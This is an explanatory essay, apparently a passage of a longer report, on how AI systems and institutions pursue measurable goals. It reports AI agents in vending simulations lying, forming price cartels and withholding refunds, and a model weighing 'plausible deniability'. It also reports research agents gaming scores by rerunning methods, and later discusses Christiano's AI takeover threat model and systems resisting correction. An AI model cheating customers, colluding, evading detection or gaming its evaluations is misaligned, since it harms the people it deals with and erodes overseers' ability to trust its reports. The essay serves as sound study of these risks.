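Anthropic's Mythos Preview went further than any of these in one respect. It turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, dictated the competitor's prices and threatened to cut off its supply.

Petersson told Latent Space that Google's and OpenAI's recent models almost never behaved like this. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in April with clean tactics, so a model did not have to lie to win. The comparison between companies is uncertain because the testers detect lies mostly by reading a model's reasoning, and Petersson acknowledged that OpenAI's models might just be better at hiding misconduct.

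Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 but a worse trader. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and paid honest suppliers about twice as much. Petersson connects the drop in earnings to Anthropic's removal of some training meant to develop business skills. That training may also have encouraged underhanded dealing, but the evidence can't establish this. Opus 4.8 earned considerably more when Andon Labs had it reason less, probably because it filled up its memory less often, so the missing training explains at most part of the drop.

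*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also had more opportunities to collude because it sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, but its rate of emails about coordination was still more than double that of Opus 4.8. Despite its cartels, Fable 5 finished the Arena behind both GPT-5.5, which never accepted an offer to fix prices, and Opus 4.8, which did.

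Opus 5 set its record running alone. In the July Arena round, it made about $7,000 and came second to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made about $7,400, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the competing models began coordinating their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, so OpenAI's newer model behaved worse than GPT-5.5.

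### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic and Andon Labs had already tried a real shop in early 2025, using a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran it for about a month. Claudius's instructions began with the same objective as the simulation, in milder words: "Your task is to generate profits". Staff could ask for products over Slack.

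Claudius lost money. Staff talked it into offering discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. An employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers, and it replied that this was an excellent point. It later announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to do what customers asked. If so, the result counts against the simplest version of the claim that AI systems efficiently pursue whatever objective people give them. Claudius had a clear objective, but its habit of pleasing people often led it to act against that objective.

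Helpfulness can't explain all of the losses, however. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind, even though buying the drinks would have pleased the customer and earned about $85. It also priced metal cubes without checking what they cost. Sonnet 3.7 was a weak shopkeeper, and a more capable model might have kept more of its helpful habits without losing money.

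### A stricter boss and better models

In the second phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and opened shops in New York and London. Claudius could now collect payment before ordering, which Anthropic says reduced the risk of customers cheating it. It also got a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, whose instructions heavily emphasised profit. The Decoder reported that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, and the business became profitable.

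The manager, Cash, probably deserves little of the credit. Cash started out strict, but would agree to an exception when Claudius described a customer's difficult situation. Petersson guesses that both were "helpful assistants" deep down, and that hours of talking to each other brought this out. By mid-2026, with a newer Sonnet model, Claudius had become better at avoiding underpricing, and Cash had moved on to new projects.

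Determined customers can still exploit a shop like this. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated another AI-run machine into giving away its entire stock.

### A store and a café in 2026

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco store run by a Claude agent called Luna. The company told Luna to do whatever it wanted with the space, and Luna hired people to staff the store. From early March to 22 June, the business took in $17,194 from 512 sales, but using the models cost $15,744, not counting rent, wages or stock. A reporter who visited in September found no customers. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, saw no clear purpose for the store except to market Andon Labs, in which case the store's own profits matter less.

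Luna's problems were mostly with memory and organisation. It lost track of its scheduling tool and closed the store at weekends although it had scheduled staff to work, explaining that the team needed a break. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written.

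Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to run Andon Labs' café in Stockholm. In May, PYMNTS published an early report, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), but within about two months Gemini had spent $15,000 with suppliers and brought in only $9,000. When a customer claimed to have a 99% discount, Gemini explained how to get a barista to apply it. Andon Labs replaced it with GPT-5.5, and results improved modestly, though Petersson cautions that Gemini had run the café during the unusual period of launch publicity.

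When GPT-5.5 was then asked to justify the café's opening hours, it concluded from past sales that they were ideal, because nobody had bought anything outside them. The café had been closed at those times, so the records could not show how many people would have come.

Petersson's account of these businesses mainly describes waste, gullibility and poor planning, not cartels or unpaid refunds. This does not show that real customers make the models honest, because other differences could explain the behaviour. The store and café have no AI-run rivals at the same address with which to fix prices, staff and customers can complain to Andon Labs, and the instruction "do whatever you want" differs from "whatever it takes".

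### Bad judgement or a game?

The models' conduct in the simulation could mean that they lack judgement about what is worth pursuing. Opus 4.6, told to maximise its balance, cheated a customer to save $3.50. But the models may have correctly understood that they were playing a game. The customer, Bonnie, was simulated, so no real person lost a refund. Petersson compares the test to asking a model to kill someone in the video game *Grand Theft Auto*. People who kill characters there don't worry us, because we trust them to tell the game from real life.

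Some of the models' reasoning supports the game explanation. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8, deciding whether to fix prices, considered what the simulation allowed and whether another agent might report it. When Andon Labs explicitly told models that they were in a simulation and that their actions affected nobody, they behaved even worse, which suggests that the possibility of real harm had partly restrained them.

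Other evidence fits this explanation poorly. Early in one run, Fable 5 ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later it considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it, although both the fraud and the cartel would have been simulated. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an action, not on how much harm it would do.

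When Andon Labs told models that their score depended only on how ethical they were, the misconduct stopped. Instructions between this and pure profit-seeking produced intermediate behaviour. So the models can recognise unethical conduct well enough to avoid it, but they often don't act on that knowledge when the instruction stresses money. This is closer to the "values amplification" claim than to a complete absence of moral understanding.

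To separate the two explanations, a tester could keep the instruction and the rewards the same and change only whether the model believed its customers were real. If the misconduct stopped when the model believed they were real, the model had probably been treating the simulation as a game. If the misconduct continued, the model was putting profit ahead of people it thought it was harming. The tester would also have to vary the chance of detection, because a model might pay a refund only to avoid a complaint.

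Models are good at recognising simulations. Andon Labs is trying to get around this by copying a real business at a particular moment, including the agent's whole history, and simulating only what happens next. Petersson says agents in these copies show much less awareness of being in a simulation, especially in the first few turns.

The company has used the method to replay an incident on one of its AI-run radio stations, where a Gemini model had agreed to play a marching song associated with the Nazis. In 25 trials per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. In some trials, Gemini's reasoning mentioned the song's history and the need for care, but it still played the song. The experiment did not involve profit, but the company could use the same method to test how models treat a customer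 who wants $3.50 back in a copy of Luna's store.

Backlund sees a danger even if the models are only playing a game. Developers train models in many simulations, some of which are presented as real. A model that has learned to doubt such claims could mistake a real shop for another simulation and cheat its customers.

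## Checkable answers: what AI research itself optimises

Developers train models in simulations partly because software can score every attempt without involving a real customer. Ease of scoring also influences which abilities AI companies develop. Models are easiest to train on *verifiable tasks*, such as writing a proof or a program that comes with tests, because a person or program can check the answers quickly, cheaply and objectively. Models have improved at these tasks very fast. Judgments about which research is worth doing are much harder to check, and the few available tests show less progress there.

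### How the training works

A developer has a model attempt a problem several times. A program then compares each final answer with a known one, or runs the model's code against tests, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a year-end review that this became a major new stage of training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He observed that models trained this way develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as splitting a problem into intermediate calculations.

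SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* describes a popular method called GRPO, which scores several answers to the same question. In its standard form, the algorithm converts the reward $r_i$ for each answer into an adjustment:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right answer gets an adjustment of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the model shifts towards the right ones. If all eight are wrong, there is no difference in reward to learn from. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

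Gao and colleagues found that learned reward models are unreliable under hard optimisation. A program that compares a number with the right answer makes far fewer mistakes, so developers can optimise against it much harder. The score is still incomplete, because a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Developers can add rewards for other qualities, such as formatting and keeping to one language.

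### Verifier's law

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicted that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. By his account, a task suits this kind of training if it meets five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
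2. Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check closely matches the real quality of the solution.
5. Solutions can be ranked from better to worse, not just marked right or wrong.

A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. By contrast, anyone can quickly propose a diet of "only bison and broccoli", but finding out whether it is good for most people would take years. Preparation can make a task easier to check, as when a teacher writes an answer key or a programmer writes thorough tests.

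Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One task it was given was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. This task meets all five conditions. The winning method also doesn't need to work on anything else, because people wanted the solution to that one problem.

Karpathy made a similar argument in November 2025, writing that a model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward. His examples of verifiable tasks included mathematics, code and time spent watching videos. Viewing time suits this training well because a platform can record it instantly for millions of people. Wei's and Karpathy's conditions help predict which numbers AI can learn to raise, but they don't show whether raising those numbers is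 desirable.

Wei's evidence for the law is weaker than it looks. He points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard tests) researchers have proposed, and that most of these were easy to verify. But he also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. AI may therefore have few recorded failures at hard-to-check work because researchers rarely scored it. A fair test of the law needs measurements of both easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks.

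### Progress in mathematics

FrontierMath, run by Epoch AI, is a set of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, originally had 48 problems. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI, a Chinese technology news site. GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13%, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to OpenAI figures reproduced by the software company Vellum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98% and calls the test saturated, meaning that the best models now score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

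OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, so it could have trained on them. The available results don't suggest that such training explains the improvement. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the 20 problems OpenAI had not seen and 25% of the 28 it had access to, a difference that could be due to chance.

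In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the proof came through Claude and is written in Lean, a language in which a program checks every logical step. The checker can confirm that a proof is valid even when no person has found one before, so no answer key was needed.

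A proof like this counts against the idea that optimising what can be measured means optimising the wrong thing. Mathematicians had wanted this proof for more than 160 years, and a valid proof is what Lean checks for. However, people had already decided that the problem was important, and Lean can confirm a trivial theorem just as reliably as a famous one.

### Choosing between research proposals

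*TASTE*, by Anthropic's Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), tested whether models can recognise promising AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the research proposals. Four experienced researchers scored each set on a five-point scale, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that the researchers had made with strong confidence, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

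Experts often disagree about such proposals. Their estimated agreement was 53% before discussion, rising afterwards to 68% for confident judgements and 77% for the final 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' favourite 60% of the time. Guessing at random would usually score between about 40% and 60% on a test of this size, so even the best model barely did better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance on this one.

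Almost all the models Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. The test's 92 pairs are too few to rank the models reliably, but no model came close to the experts.

The low scores may partly reflect how the test works. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the model had enough time. They calculated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

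The test also measures agreement with experts, not whether a proposal led to useful results. A model that predicted success better than the experts would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. Finding out who was right would mean doing the research, which could take months per proposal.

Research judgement is a poor fit for the training that worked in mathematics because experts often disagree, checking is slow, and each label takes several people. Gao and colleagues' much older reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to learn much, and 92 pairs would probably be too few today as well.

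### Designing experiments and choosing questions

Models do much better when someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with less than half as much computing for experiments, an estimated advantage of 2.3 times (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

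Even in this study, the conclusion about progress depends on the measure. The leading models' performance, measured by how efficiently they use computing, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, much faster than before. When performance is measured by final scores instead, the doubling time is about 14.6 months, with no sign of a speed-up.

Political science shows a similar split. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models' ideas with published work by a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

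*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a different weakness. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals using research published up to 2025, and the study compared these with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of that research but fell far short on specific approaches. This comparison measures how well a model anticipates other people's choices, so a good idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would count as a miss.

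*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations, which avoids having to ask experts how much each paper helped its field. Citations are easy to count, but they also reflect fashion and the size of a field. Researchers testing judgement about what is worthwhile are therefore also tempted to use whatever they can count.

### Automated research on alignment failures

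Some safety research is easy to score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to harmful requests. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each trial took about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents used the scores to plan their next attempts.

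The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the improvements on these benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve even one of them. The researchers also hid one benchmark from the agents for each of the ten problems, and the agents' top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others, so using several different measures seems to have been important.

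The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so probably benefited from some luck. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results.

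Some agents tried to exploit that luck. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the methods the researchers reported as best came from cheating.

### What "measurable" leaves out

The agents also had to preserve three general abilities, which the researchers measured with tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The program rejected a method only if it caused a statistically clear decline, which in practice meant a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell in all ten of the reported methods, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if the results were independent, chance would produce all ten only about once in a thousand times. The search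 seems to have improved safety partly by sacrificing some instruction-following, which the rules allowed, much as the machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model takes resources from whatever its objective omits.

The researchers say their methods may have harmed abilities they did not measure. They also did not check whether the improvements would last through further training on other tasks.

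A larger omission is any failure without a benchmark. Chen's agents could reduce sycophancy because researchers had already built benchmarks for it, one of them in 2023. A benchmark also helps only if developers use it, and OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 without a sycophancy test. Someone has to notice a new kind of failure and describe it precisely before an agent can work on it. That delay could be harmful, because some failures are too rare or minor in today's models for anyone to study but could matter in stronger ones.

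Time is another limit. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each trial was short. Some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and a researcher might need many such runs to observe them reliably. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. If so, safety could fall behind capability even at AI companies that value both equally.

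### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI has measured how well its agents do real research work. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* examined how coding agents affect its own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
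|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also varied by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes this as good monitoring but shaky core engineering.

Verifiability alone does not predict this order. Code is a standard example of checkable work, because researchers can test whether it gives the right output and time how fast it runs. Watching a training run seems to require more judgement, since a strange pattern in the data may or may not matter.

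One possible explanation is that code for serving models is harder to check than it looks. It has to work on many machines at once, and some faults may appear only under heavy use, after the code has passed every quick test. Those tests would then fail Wei's condition that a check should closely match real quality. Writing this code may also be a bigger job than monitoring, and the table shows that agents succeed less often on longer tasks. Finally, OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, so the figures may compare routine monitoring with unusually difficult programming.

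Verifiability seems to explain only part of models' uneven results. Karpathy suggests another reason, that models are good at whatever companies include in their training. In a 2026 talk quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he said that users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing". Dubach's example is chess, at which GPT-4 was far better than GPT-3.5. Chess was equally easy to check for both models, so verifiability can't explain the improvement. A company has to decide that a checkable task is worth training on, perhaps because customers will pay for it or because it makes a good demonstration.

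OpenAI's report also lists lines of code changed and research experiments among its measures of output. Both are easy to count, but, like the number of papers a scientist publishes, both counts can rise without any improvement in what people learn.

### Making more work checkable

Besides using answer keys and program tests, developers can write down what a good answer should contain and have another model grade responses against those criteria. Chen and colleagues did this with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents difficult situations for another and then judges its behaviour. For example, a clear refusal of a harmful request scores 1, while concrete, usable help scores 8 to 10.

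In a test of how far this approach can go, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model, and tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best scored 65% on the alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through all of Anthropic's alignment training. This shows that a model's judgements, based on written criteria, can guide training without an answer key. But Sonnet 5 had optimised this score, so the two versions may differ more in situations the audit didn't cover.

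Training on checkable work may also improve work that is harder to check. In Chen's main experiment, models trained to do well on benchmarks also behaved better in the open-ended Petri audits on almost every problem. The agents had not optimised the audit scores, so this is fairly good evidence that the improvement carried over. But the evidence covers specific kinds of bad behaviour, and the audit situations targeted the same behaviours as the benchmarks.

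The evidence for broader skills is less encouraging. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on olympiad-style science questions but 25% on open-ended research tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*. That model is now old, and the research tasks may have been harder. In the more recent *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

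None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training on verifiable tasks, because the models differ in many other ways. A developer could measure that effect by training copies of one model on increasing amounts of mathematics and code, then asking experts to judge their research proposals without knowing which copy wrote them. If the proposals kept improving with more of this training, the difficulty of checking research judgement would be less of an obstacle than TASTE suggests.

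Valuable work in many fields is hard to evaluate, so companies have a commercial reason to find better ways of evaluating it. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that a lot of effort will go into this, but warns that solutions may come too late for safety research if AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI first. Much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, but the essay argues that some of it may be even harder to evaluate than hard-to-check work in other fields.

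## Why the measurable goal gets chosen

AI companies train models on checkable tasks for much the same reason that universities count papers: the results come quickly and people can agree on them. Ease of measurement explains some of the seven cases better than others, though. The table gives one example of each.

| Case | What people wanted | What they measured | Who chose the measure | Who lost | What changed |
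|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement: X's feed | Posts worth reading; for X, also revenue | Predicted replies, likes and other reactions | X | Users shown angry political posts they didn't want | Less weight on replies to strangers, labels for bait |
| Cost: the hospital risk score | Extra care for the sickest patients | Predicted spending | A software company and its hospital customers | Black patients who missed out on places | A label combining health and cost |
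| Volume: research papers | Sound findings | Number of publications | Universities and funders | Moderators, and authors waiting for them | arXiv's limit of two papers a month |
| User approval: GPT-4o | Helpful answers | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other rewards | OpenAI | Users encouraged in bad ideas | Withdrawal of the update, new sycophancy tests |
| Audience choice: El and Zou's experiment | Messages that persuade and are true | Votes of a simulated audience | The researchers | Nobody real, but real readers would be misled | Penalties for dishonest methods in later studies |
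| Profit: vending machines | Agents that can run a business | Bank balance | Andon Labs | Simulated customers and rivals | Tests that copy real businesses |
| Checkable answers: AI research | Useful research, including safety research | Scores on tests and benchmarks | AI companies | Possibly everyone, if safety falls behind | Written criteria that models use to grade work |

People chose the measure in every row, and those who were worse off because of it rarely had a say. Most of these cases are known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often measures fail, but they do give some evidence about why people chose these measures.

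### Four causes

A training algorithm can't adjust a model towards "better care" until someone has turned that into a number for each patient, and the hospital's records already contained one, in dollars. El and Zou got their number by counting votes. In mathematics, a program produces it by marking answers right or wrong. The need for a number doesn't explain why a particular one was chosen. The researchers who examined the hospital score showed that cost wasn't the only option by training another model on the same kind of data to predict chronic conditions.

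Organisations also need figures they can compare and defend. A university can't closely read everything that every job candidate has written, but it can count their publications. The historian Theodore Porter argued that numbers appeal partly because, even without their context, they mean roughly the same thing to people who have never met. People who have to justify a decision can also protect themselves by citing a number. OpenAI could cite figures to defend releasing its GPT-4o update, but to defend a delay it would have had to rely on a few testers' hunch. CMS needed a payment rule it could audit, and it can count refusals far more easily than it can establish whether each patient needed the treatment.

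Another cause is that fast feedback gets used before slow feedback is available. A click takes seconds and a thumbs-up perhaps a minute, but people may not regret bad advice for weeks, and a false scientific finding can stand for years. A company that tests a change for two weeks will learn a lot about clicks and almost nothing about regret. Klarna could see its savings within a month but admitted the loss of quality more than a year later. Even when everyone agrees that the slow measure is better, its results often arrive after the decision has been made.

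Competition rewards whoever pursues what can be measured. This is clearest when the measure is volume. A publisher of careful articles may earn less than one who buys a thousand cheap ones, and a slow, thorough scientist may lose a job to a faster one. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) describes American police departments that use cheap predictive software with a racial bias. A chief who recognised the problem could hire staff to deal with it, but on a fixed budget that would probably raise the department's reported crime figures, on which the chief's career depends.

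Competition can also discourage the pursuit of bad measures. A firm that chases revenue growth recklessly may go bankrupt, and one that keeps customers this month by annoying them will lose them next year. Klarna's reversal fits this pattern. The pressure towards bad measures is strongest where success depends on people who judge by the figures, such as a hiring committee or the officials who set a police budget. It is weaker where customers eventually learn from experience how good the service is.

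Some choices can be explained without any of these reasons. X sells advertising, so it would probably rank posts by something close to engagement even if it could record users' considered opinions just as easily.

### When people adopt the measure as their own

Social scientists described similar pressures well before modern machine learning. Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated in the 1970s, holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. The McNamara fallacy is to measure what is easy, ignore the rest, and end up believing that the rest doesn't matter. It is named after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War, whose department tracked progress partly by counting enemy dead. Accounting researchers use the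 term *surrogation* when managers treat a measure as if it were the thing it represents, for example by equating a survey score with customer loyalty.

Nguyen's *value capture* goes further, because the person's own values change. Someone with rich and partly unformed values enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and begins to reason with that version instead. His example is the couple who gave up the opera for their step counts. Scientists who publish thin papers to keep their jobs may hate doing it, and would stop if the university stopped counting. A scientist whose values had been captured would carry on, because they would now believe that good science means a long list of papers.

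Nguyen's related idea of *value collapse* explains why this is hard to undo. People notice things that bear on what they value. Once a metric defines precisely what counts, they pay less attention to everything else, including evidence that the metric is incomplete. AI could strengthen the effect. A person reading job applications sometimes notices a quality that the firm hadn't thought to ask for, and the firm learns something about what it wants. Software that scores applications only on the firm's existing criteria will miss that quality in every applicant.

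The mechanism is plausible, but the seven cases contain little direct evidence for it. None of the studies measured people's values before and after they started using a metric. Incentives alone can explain most of the behaviour in the table.

### What machine learning adds

All of these pressures existed before AI. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano argued that machine learning makes them worse by increasing people's ability to "get what we can measure". Suppose you want to convince Bob to vote for Alice. You can try many approaches and keep whichever works, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for the action most likely to win his vote. If instead you want to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, trial and error is little use, because you get no result that shows whether you succeeded. You have to understand what you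 are doing and why it should help.

Christiano gives five pairs of goals:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Giving them more knowledge |
| Raising the life satisfaction they report | Helping them live well |
| Lowering reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing their wealth on paper | Increasing their real control over resources |

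People already find measurable goals easier to pursue. Machine learning widens the gap because it can test an enormous number of strategies, but only for goals whose results can be scored. Christiano expects this to combine with the institutional pressures that already favour measurable goals. For now, people who discuss what future they want have a lot of influence over what happens. He expects a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which human reasoning counts for less as reasoning developed by trial and error becomes stronger, until society's direction depends on powerful optimisation of goals that are easy to measure.

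In the persuasion experiments, models tended to become less accurate as they became more persuasive, which fits the first pair well. The argument assumes only that people get better at pursuing measured goals much faster than at pursuing other goals, not that the measured goals are bad.

### Objections from history and from understanding

Critics have replied that people usually notice when a new tool is solving the wrong problem. The mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way of solving a large class of optimisation problems, in the late 1940s. He later used it to plan his own diet, and the computer's answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar, the next answer included 200 stock cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate sensibly. Computers went on to solve many useful problems, and people kept caring about love and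 justice even though nobody could calculate them.

But the algorithm only recommended that Dantzig drink the vinegar, and he could decline. Its mistake was also obviously ridiculous. A system that acts by itself can do damage before anyone looks, and its mistakes may be subtle. Defenders of Christiano's argument also say that it concerns a future in which AI runs most of the economy, and that a diet plan is a poor precedent for that.

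Another objection was that by the end of the 2010s, machine learning had been in ordinary use for years with little sign of the predicted trend. There is now stronger evidence on both sides. The seven cases include harm from pursuing measurable objectives, but OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days and Klarna changed course in little more than a year. People do notice such harm, at least when it is visible and they have a reason to care.

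Machine learning has had weaknesses other than its reliance on measurable goals, such as needing huge datasets and struggling with cause and effect. The usual argument for focusing on measurability is that better methods will probably overcome those weaknesses, but even a better method has nothing to optimize if the goal isn't measured. There is reason for some caution about this argument, because OpenAI's agents succeeded unevenly on the company's own research tasks, and ease of checking explained only part of the variation.

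A deeper objection is that a system that understands the world doesn't need trial and error to pursue a distant goal. Developers could train it on short tasks with clear feedback, and it could then apply what it had learned to long tasks without feedback, much as a person told what to do in a new job soon understands aims that nobody has quantified. Christiano answered that the developers themselves rely on trial and error. They don't understand what a trained model is doing, so they have to select models by the results they can observe. A model may learn to plan over longer periods and still pursue the measurable version of its goal.

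He considered this an open empirical question, and the results since then have been mixed. The benefits of Chen and colleagues' benchmark training carried over to open-ended audits, but great skill at mathematics has not made models good at choosing between research proposals.

### Could people correct the mistake later?

In the comments on Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that the slow version of this failure could last. He argued that if people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo problems such as Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If they have already lost the power to undo such problems, they will lose almost all control over the future. He also thought the wording misled readers into picturing humans gradually becoming irrelevant, when the end state includes AI systems in control of military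 force.

Christiano accepted that he had communicated the end state badly, but still thought the important mistakes would come earlier and look less dramatic. Developers could probably train systems to avoid obvious disasters, for instance by training them to act in ways that people would rate as acceptable on video. The videos would then keep looking fine after things had gone wrong in ways too complicated for people to follow. Shulman pointed out that a system rewarded for good videos might tamper with the camera. Christiano thought a weaker AI would probably catch early hints of tampering, though not forever. In 2019, his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

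Clarke's essay lists five reasons correction might fail. No competitor can give up a profitable system on its own. People who benefit will lobby against regulation. The evidence will be ambiguous, partly because developers turn the clear, easy measures into objectives, so those measures will probably be improving. Society may come to depend on the systems, and the systems themselves may resist being changed. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, considered the last two the main reasons to expect a permanent loss of control.

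So far the cases show only the first three obstacles clearly. Musicians and fraudsters kept uploading AI tracks after Deezer changed its rules, because other services still accepted them. A fall in injections under the Medicare pilot could mean less waste or less care. Nothing in these cases resembles an AI system preventing people from replacing it.

### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano has become much more worried. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant a situation where AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk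 over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

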